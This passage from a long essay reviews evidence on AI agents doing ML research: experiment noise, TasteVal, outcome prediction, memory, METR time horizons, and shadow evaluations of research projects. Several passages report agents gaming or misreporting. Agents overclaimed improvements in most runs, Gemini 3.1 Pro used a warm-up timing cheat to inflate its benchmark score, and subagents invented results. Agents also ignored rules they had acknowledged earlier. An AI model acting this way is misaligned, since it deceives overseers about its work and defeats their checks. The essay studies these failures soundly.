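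Some experiments are much noisier than that. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes one training update that scored anywhere from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds. At the noise level typical of the paper's less stable experiments, a real improvement of 7.7 percentage points would look harmful in 33–44% of single-run comparisons. By the formula above, reducing that error rate below 5% would take about 82 runs of each version. Few research budgets allow that many runs, so a researcher should look for larger effects or a less noisy measurement.

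Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments in *TasteVal* nine times each and found that noise moved the score by about a fifth as much as a typical step from one experiment to the next. This may explain how models can neglect noise and still do well. A typical step is easy to see, although small gains late in a run may not be. The strongest models were also among the best at choosing final submissions whose validation scores held up on the test set. The experts' habit of measuring the noise first would help more on a noisier problem.

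The same weakness shows up in agents' own accounts of their work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 agent runs on language model post-training, chip design and a training-speed contest. It compared the improvements that agents claimed with the logged results and found that only 16–29% were real.

Shi and colleagues also looked at what agents did when evidence contradicted one of their research ideas. GPT-5.6 repaired the idea or stated a cause for the failure 43% of the time, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did so 67% of the time. Otherwise the agents moved on. That can be sensible when only the score matters and the next idea is easy to test, but it is a bad habit when the experiment was meant to find out how something works. These figures depend on a language model's reading of the records, although a program checked that every passage it quoted appeared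 in them.

### Good experiments without inventions

The models' success on *TasteVal* didn't come from inventing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' official submissions into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published components in a new way, using each more or less as published.
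- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one published component.
- *Invented* submissions contain at least one structural component that isn't in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, in case models had proposed inventions that failed, and found none. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5x were composed, and most from runs below that were tuned. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

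The experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little time to develop a new component, when combining known ones already gives good results.

Still, the human sample is small. If experts invented something in one run out of ten, their 24 runs would contain no inventions about 8% of the time. The models had far more chances, so even a rare tendency to invent would probably have shown up. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had months to work, about a third of the later records were inventions. *TasteVal* shows that a researcher can beat experts on a short project without inventing anything, but it can't show how well that would work on a longer one.

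### Predicting results before paying for them

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make such predictions, using 288 ideas for improving or worsening the solutions to eight past machine learning competitions. Models saw the current program, its score, the idea and the resulting change to the code, and predicted the new score. Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change in score correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra reached an *R*² of 0.38 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 only 0.13.

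An *R*² of 0.49 can reduce the number of experiments needed. If results follow a bell curve, the idea that a model ranks highest gains on average √*R*² times as much as the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 this is 70%. With ten candidate ideas, running only its top-ranked idea would be worth about as much as running four or five at random and keeping the best. A bell curve has few extreme outliers, so the saving would be smaller where a few ideas are far better than the rest, as they seem to be in much of AI research.

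Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. For each unit of actual change, Opus 5.5's predictions moved by only 0.61 units. But a forecaster with incomplete knowledge should make predictions that vary less than the results do. If every prediction were the best possible guess given what the forecaster knew, this slope would equal *R*², which is 0.49 for Opus 5.5. Its actual slope was higher, so its predictions were slightly too bold. Looking at the same data from the other direction,

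$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}}=\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx 0.80,$$

so each extra unit of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted came with about 0.8 units of real improvement. The other four models were bolder still.

The 82% accuracy is probably inflated. To get a balanced sample, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, and a deliberately harmful change, even a plausible one, may be easier to recognize than a well-meant one that fails. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's *R*² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, so a lab couldn't rely on its predictions for a new kind of problem without testing them first.

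*TasteVal* includes a similar test, in which models predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four of its tasks. They can see the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. A simple baseline predicts that each score will equal the last one, and noise limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the noise limit. This skill has improved slowly, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The compute multiplier rose eightfold while prediction improved gradually, so most of that rise probably came from something else, such as proposing better experiments or learning more from their results.

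### What more thinking adds

Changing how long a model thinks is a good way to separate reasoning from stored experience, because what the model learned in training stays the same. On *TasteVal*, with the same GPU budget each time, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. More thinking made its experiments more than twice as efficient, which is some of the most direct evidence that general reasoning contributes to research taste.

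Jaffe and Sherburn then went further by preventing the model from sitting idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens of thoughts and notes. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing the results and to decide in advance when it would abandon an experiment. It also read more widely. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as it was at maximum effort, and cost 53% more. But the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may not have made the model more efficient.

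More reasoning seems to help only models that are already strong. Bansal and colleagues found that it improved the predictions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra but made little difference to those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Any model must eventually run out of useful conclusions to draw from its existing results and need another experiment. The results for Opus 5.0 suggest that models often stop reasoning well before that point.

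### When nobody supplies the score

Since much of AI research has no ready-made score, Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four *TasteVal* tasks without the validation set or the scoring program. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

The visible score therefore accounted for roughly half of the models' efficiency, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores and would presumably also have done worse without them, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with people under equal conditions.

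Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Working out what to measure is part of designing an experiment, and the newer model did it better here. But both models lost a similar share of their efficiency when they had to invent a score, so that disadvantage doesn't seem to have shrunk.

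### Larger experiments and open problems

Every *TasteVal* task fits on one GPU, and scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run. If each experiment took a week, as a large training run might, running 24 in sequence would take more than five months. A lab would instead run many at once, so researchers would have fewer chances to correct a bad first guess. Models that learn quickly from feedback would lose some of that advantage, and predicting results would matter more. But models could direct hundreds of parallel experiments more easily than a person could, so it isn't clear whether larger experiments would favor models or people.

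The tasks also leave out the choice of problem, which may be the more important omission. Somebody else had decided that each problem was worth solving and had checked that an expert could make good progress on it within 40 GPU-hours, assurances that a researcher choosing a problem doesn't have. Skill at running experiments doesn't necessarily carry over to this choice. Fable 5 still trailed safety researchers on Baig and colleagues' test of judging proposals, which gives no feedback from experiments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

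## Keeping a long project coherent

*TasteVal* runs last five days at most, while research projects often last for months. By the end, somebody has to remember which ideas failed and why, which version of the code produced which result, and what the project was supposed to find out. People forget a lot of this, but their memory carries over from week to week, and a language model has nothing quite like that.

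### The context window

A model draws on information in its weights and its context window. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it produces the next token. For an agent, this includes its instructions, everything it has written, the files it has opened and the output of the programs it has run. Some leading models have windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. In a long project, training logs and code can fill even that, and the model then has no access to whatever no longer fits.

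Trouble can start well before the window is full. A model finds relevant text through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a simplified case, one token holds the fact the model needs, and its score is higher by Δ than the score of each of the other *N* − 1 tokens. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}.$$

If Δ is 10, the token gets 69% of the weight in a window of 10,000 tokens, 18% in one of 100,000 and 2% in one of a million. Real models do much better than this, because they run many attention calculations side by side and developers train them on long texts. But an instruction from the start of a project still shares attention with everything that came after it, which is one reason an agent may stop following it. Few training texts have an ending that depends on a detail from hundreds of pages earlier, so models also get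 less practice at using such details than at short tasks.

### Notes and files

Developers have several substitutes for memory. When the context window fills up, the scaffold can have the model summarize the history and continue from the summary. The agent can also keep notes, or save its work in files and reopen them later. Developers can also split the project among several agents, each with its own window.

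Each of these methods can leave an agent without information it needs. A summary drops details that looked unimportant at the time, such as an odd warning that would have explained a later failure. A file keeps the details but is useless if the agent doesn't open it. Agents that share a project tend to send one another short messages that omit details. The choice of method can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

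*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system built around shared files. A coordinating agent sees only short summaries and an index of the files. It hands work to specialists, which read papers, set priorities, write code or run experiments. Each specialist starts from the index, opens the files it needs and records what it did before it finishes. Agents can add to the experiment logs but not delete from them, so records of failures are kept. The system also keeps old versions of plans and analyses alongside the current ones.

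Chen and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents rebuild the experiments of published machine learning papers from scratch. MLE-Bench Lite consists of 22 past machine learning competitions, and the score is the share in which the agent's entry would have won a medal. Removing the shared files lowered the PaperBench score by 6.41 points and the MLE-Bench Lite score by 31.82 points. The second drop, from about 82% to 50%, is equivalent to losing medals in seven competitions. Removing the files hurt performance most in later rounds of improvement, which makes sense if they work as a memory, since an agent writing its first version has little earlier work to draw on.

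The test was harsh, though, because these agents were designed to communicate through files, and a system designed without them would have had another way to pass information along. A comparison with a different system is fairer. Running GLM-5, an open-weight model, AiScientist averaged 33.73 on PaperBench, against 29.45 for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. It did better on 14 of the 20 papers and cost a little over a third as much. Good organization can apparently make up for a weaker model, although AiScientist also divides the work among specialists, so the result isn't due to the files alone.

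### Learning from experience

Even excellent notes are different from learning. A researcher who has trained models for years can see that a training curve looks wrong without consulting a notebook, because practice has changed how they see it. An agent's notes don't change its weights, so it has to reread them every time, and they contain only what it managed to put into words. Developers can train the next model on records of past projects, but that usually comes too late for the project that produced the records.

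*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well agents use their experience. It ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks (756 runs). Each task gave the agent a correct but deliberately poor program, such as slow GPU code or a weak model, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. An automatic grader scored the result from 0 to 1, using the starting version and an expert's solution as reference points.

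To measure the value of experience within a task, Li and colleagues stopped each agent about halfway through and made a copy that kept the program but lost the agent's history, notes and code comments. They compared the next attempt by each version. For six of the seven models, the version with its memory intact scored higher on average, by 0.04 (Opus 4.7) to 0.15 (LongCat-2.0). The exception, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 0.01 lower with its memory intact, mostly because a few of its unfinished attempts scored zero. Opus 4.7 may have gained so little because it could find good solutions without much help from its history.

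Experience helped less reliably when agents applied it to a new task. Each model wrote down lessons from one task and then attempted others of the same broad type. The lessons raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 and GPT-5.5's by 0.063, made no difference to Opus 4.7's, and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. DeepSeek's lessons were mainly to check the rules of the task and undo bad changes. Thirteen of its 57 runs scored zero without the lessons, and none did with them.

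Narrower lessons could do harm. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds caching results on a task whose inputs rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried a cheat from one task to another. It computed an answer during the warm-up and returned it once the timer was running, which raised its best score by 0.62 without making the program faster.

A model did better with lessons it had written for itself than with access to the complete files from an earlier task. So an agent has to work out what was worth learning, not just store everything.

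### How errors compound

An agent with a perfect memory would still find long projects harder than short ones, for the same reason that models get long sums wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the project, the chance of getting through *n* steps is $p^n$, which falls to one half when

$$n=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% reliability, the figure rises to about 693 steps. A test of single steps would barely show the difference between the two agents.

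If this explanation were complete, long work would differ from short work only in degree. Persistence wouldn't be a separate ability, and a model that kept getting more reliable at ordinary steps could eventually finish projects of any length. This is close to the same-operations reading of research.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, it received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Asked to do as many steps as possible in one reply, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 just over 400. Scaling therefore helps a good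 deal with long execution, as the formula suggests.

But the formula holds only if *p* stays the same and one error doesn't affect the next, and neither was true in this experiment. Accuracy fell as the history grew, even when the history contained only correct answers, and it fell further when the history contained planted errors. A language model produces likely continuations, and after a page of mistakes another mistake is fairly likely. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect, but models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided it.

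Errors that cause other errors can add up quickly. If each one leads to *m* more on average, a single original error turns into

$$1+m+m^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

errors in total. That is two if *m* is 0.5 and ten if *m* is 0.9, and if *m* reaches 1 the total has no limit. Research offers many ways for this to happen. For example, a mistake in preparing a dataset spoils every experiment that uses it, along with any plans based on the results.

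Repairing errors has the opposite effect. If an agent fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that is 99% reliable and repairs nine out of ten errors can sustain as long a project as one that is 99.9% reliable and repairs none. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. However, an agent must notice an error to repair it. Crashes are easy to notice, but a plausible, incorrect measurement can go undetected for months.

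### Strong and weak runs

The 756 runs show more realistically what keeps a long project on course. The seven models differed more in consistency than in their ability to write working code, since all of them scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for execution. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.237 for the average of three runs but only 0.122 for the best of three, so weaker models could often find a good solution, but not reliably.

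The table lists the models by average score, highest first. An "attempt" is a saved version of the program that the scoring program evaluated.

| Model | Share of its best score reached on the first attempt | Share of the remaining room filled later | Share of its best score kept at the end | Attempts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 53% | 53% | 98% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46% | 51% | 96% | 16.0 |
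| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 47% | 96% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 17% | 99% | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 53% | 34% | 93% | 5.2 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 58% | 29% | 96% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 33% | 80% | 4.9 |

The top three models made at least ten attempts per run and kept finding improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of the way to its best score right away and then did little more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final score was a fifth below its best, because it often submitted something worse than a version it already had. Ability may partly determine the number of attempts, since an agent that has run out of ideas has little reason to continue.

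Where agents struggled also depended on the kind of work. In model development, they nearly always produced something that ran, but this was where they were worst at keeping gains and recovering from setbacks. With low-level GPU code, they mainly struggled to find an improvement at all.

A better scaffold can correct some of this. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold around LongCat-2.0 over four rounds. The revised scaffold had the agent save every confirmed improvement and restore the best one before finishing. After every five saved versions, it also prompted the agent to consider whether progress had stalled and a larger change was needed. On one task, the prompt came just before the agent switched from Python to C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

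Average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the scaffold and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, but did not clearly improve on different kinds of task. A few standing instructions can therefore provide some of the discipline that a model lacks. They don't seem to provide originality. Across the whole study, only three of the 252 best solutions counted as new approaches.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

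Nobody can easily count the steps in a real project, so METR measures a task by how long skilled people take to do it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

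$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where *t* is the human time and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. It describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent itself is usually several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by early 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, was at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable.

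METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and adds much longer tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. If the horizon were growing only because errors were becoming rarer, doubling every 3.6 months would mean that the rate of unrepaired errors was falling about tenfold a year.

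The trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Most human times in the November update are also estimates. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applied to the newest figure, a horizon of one 40-hour week could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

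Equal multiples of the time tasks take humans also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

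### What the well-specified tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have clear goals that a program can check. The people who attempt them start without any background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people towards goals that are hard to score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

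Even on METR's own tasks, compounding error doesn't explain the failures very well. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, all six attempts would succeed on only one task in 64, and all six would fail just as rarely. GPT-5 evidently could do some of these tasks and lacked something that others required. Making fewer slips doesn't help much with a step the model can't do at all, so part of the growth in time horizons must come from models learning to do new things.

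Results from inside OpenAI suggest the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and a constant error rate would finish a three-hour task about 95% of the time. The two figures may not cover the same models, and researchers may delegate especially awkward tasks, but the gap is much too large for length to explain. Something about real research tasks makes them harder than METR's tasks of the same length.

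Keeping a long project coherent may depend partly on judgment. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at designing evaluations, though. Faisal notes that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Open-ended projects add further problems, such as agents that drift from their instructions or don't abandon an approach that isn't working.

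## Carrying out a whole research project

In most tests of research ability, people make the decisions that connect the separate tasks. *TasteVal* gives a model a problem worth solving and a score to raise, and PaperBench gives an agent the design of somebody else's experiments. Researchers running their own projects must decide what evidence would settle the question, when to abandon a line of work, and when the result is good enough to stop. An agent could do every separate task well and still ruin the project by making these decisions badly.

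They are hard partly because a failed experiment is ambiguous. Suppose a researcher thinks an approach has a 30% chance of working, tries it on a small dataset and sees no benefit. Let *w* be the chance that such a test would reveal an approach that does work, and suppose that the test wrongly favors a useless approach 5% of the time. The chance that the approach works despite the failed test is

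$$\frac{0.3(1-w)}{0.3(1-w)+0.7\times 0.95}.$$

If *w* is 90%, the chance that the approach works is about 4%, and moving on is sensible. If *w* is only 30%, the chance is 24%, hardly lower than before the test. Someone who drops six approaches after tests this weak has learned very little. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one works is still about 81%.

### Papers under blind review

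The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, the best-known system for carrying out whole research projects. It comes up with an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and writes a paper about the results. The second version searches through possible experiments as a tree, extending the branches that look promising, and doesn't need people to supply a code template. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

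*Nature* published a paper about the AI Scientist in 2026. People wrote that paper, so its acceptance was a judgment of their work, not of another paper by the system.

One acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Workshops are also easier to get into than the main conference. And because generating a paper is cheap, a developer can produce many, submit some and announce only the acceptances.

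Peer review is a noisy test even with full reporting. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter, each accepts 12.5% of all papers against the other's judgment, which is half of the papers it accepts.

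Intology's system Zochi passed a harder test in 2025, when the language-processing conference ACL accepted its paper for the main proceedings. But people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, and the problem of undisclosed failures is the same.

### Shadow evaluations

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues in CRUX, a group whose core team is at Princeton University, published a different kind of test, called a *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question. According to the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, collaborators at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the idea.

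The group took questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's stable patterns of behavior into separate traits, and measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. For the "TabPFN" question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The agent also had to show why the method depended on something special about these models.

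Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for GPUs, web access and six days. Each could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. The organizers stepped in three times. They repaired a bug in the scaffold, added the sixth day when the agents submitted papers that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", and asked for more readable rewrites.

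| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Model credit spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 (original paper: 52) | 36 (original paper: 69) |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6, reject | 1 out of 6, strong reject |

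The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, including repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines that were missing a system directory. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators had also given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

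The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting, including that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave broadly. But neither paper made real progress on its question.

The same model, Opus 4.8, reached final scores on *TasteVal* about equal to those of the best expert on each task. The two tests differ in many ways, but a model that can match experts on a scored problem can't be counted on to produce a good paper when there is no score.

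### How the two projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five kinds of failure. The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires. They relied on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that a detector gains nothing from access to the model's internals, though six failures in weak tests are poor evidence for that claim. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

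The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that human experts later raised. In the Personas project, it objected that the agent had chosen the traits by hand and that they were "the friendliest possible case". The agents mostly replied by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who co-wrote the original Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

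A researcher without a better idea can still go back and start again, but neither agent did. They reran experiments and added checks, but made no fundamental change of direction after the first day. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the earlier attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

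Poor awareness of resources made this worse. The agents had plenty of time and budget left for a second attempt, and they checked both often. Yet one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The last failure was instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Only one agent used the paid review it had been given. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

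Cheating was a major problem on the speedruns but not a significant one here. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

### How far to trust a sample of two

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The result was similar, with experiments that were too small, a contribution that wasn't new and badly formatted figures. This agent did find a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, while the first agent had used mostly artificial shifts. Its budgeting failed in the opposite direction. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses,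 which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two questions and three full runs are still a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser was on CRUX's core team and had co-written the TabPFN paper. The team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Such bias could easily get a borderline paper rejected, but it explains these scores less convincingly, because the reviewers' complaints were specific and the agents' own AI reviewer had made many of them too.

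The lack of a human comparison matters more. The original authors worked for months, and nobody gave a capable researcher the same question and six days. Most human submissions to NeurIPS also fail. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left time and money unspent, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number. That is a good reply to the claim that a bigger budget would have made these runs succeed, but it doesn't show how many people would have done better in six days.

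The study also required a paper, so an honest agent that found nothing after six days could only report that by writing up a negative result. This may partly explain why both agents wrote one.

The title of the team's essay is therefore too broad for the evidence, which is also getting old. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't include Fable 5 in the first study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. On *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier nearly tripled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. A similar gain in handling whole projects would make a score of 1 or 2 out of date. But skill at experiments has already differed once from skill at whole projects, so the first is a poor guide to the second.

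### The same failures in other sciences

A much larger study from the same month makes it less likely that the CRUX agents were just unlucky. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoResearchEval, 100 tasks based on published papers in seven sciences. The agent is told what was known before the paper and what remained puzzling, but not the method or the findings. It then plans a study, searches the literature, runs an analysis, interprets it, writes a report and reviews its own work. In 30 of the tasks, the agent has a number to improve. The other 70 are open-ended, so the agent has no measure of whether it is getting closer.

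Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs. Fei and colleagues had experts read some of the runs in full and describe what went wrong, then grouped the problems into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the agents' code, logs and data then checked the remaining runs for these patterns.

With access to all the files, the judge found 81% of the failures that humans had labeled in 50 runs, while a model that read only the transcript in a single pass found 64%. A conference reviewer who sees only the paper would probably miss some failures, such as a reported result that the agent's code doesn't produce or a reported method that the logs show it never used.

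Fei and colleagues conclude that in all of these patterns, agents lack a "metacognitive loop", in which they would check what they wrote against what they found, revise it if it didn't hold up, and question whether the approach was sound. Something similar happened in the shadow evaluations, where the agents received accurate criticism but didn't rethink the project.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the study supports it less firmly than it supports the individual failures. Human annotators found it harder to agree on failures that required judging an agent's thinking than on those that left concrete traces. Fei and colleagues are also less certain about the patterns involving cognitive depth and adaptability, which are the ones a claim about metacognition most depends on.

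Fei and colleagues also attribute the problem to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But six combinations used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. The results would look the same if none of the common scaffolds makes an agent reconsider its plan. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether a better scaffold could make up for the missing loop.

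### Would an agent make the choices people made?

Another way to study these decisions is to compare them with the ones researchers made. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) did this for 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Its framework, AutoHRS, gives an agent three tasks for each paper: proposing an idea from the paper's references and a broad direction such as "LLM Reasoning", planning experiments for the paper's real idea, and writing a paper from the real findings.

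A model compares each output with a checklist drawn from the human version, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The total is a weighted average. For ideas, the weights are 20% for the research problem, 25% for the gap in earlier work, 25% for the motivation and 30% for the method.

The agents' ideas scored only 0.15 on average, and the idea closest to the human one scored 0.29. Their experiment plans scored 0.36 and their written papers 0.65. The agents were much better at naming the general problem than at reproducing the motivation or the method, and their experiment plans relied on common models and standard metrics.

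These scores measure how closely an agent's work resembles the human authors' work, not its quality. An agent with a better idea would score badly, and so might another group of excellent researchers, since a direction as broad as "LLM Reasoning" leaves room for thousands of good papers. No people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows how they would score. The idea scores rose steadily as the direction became more specific, which suggests that part of the gap came from how little information the agents had. This may also explain why researchers in the shadow evaluations recognized the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own, since those agents had started from a precise question and several paragraphs of context.

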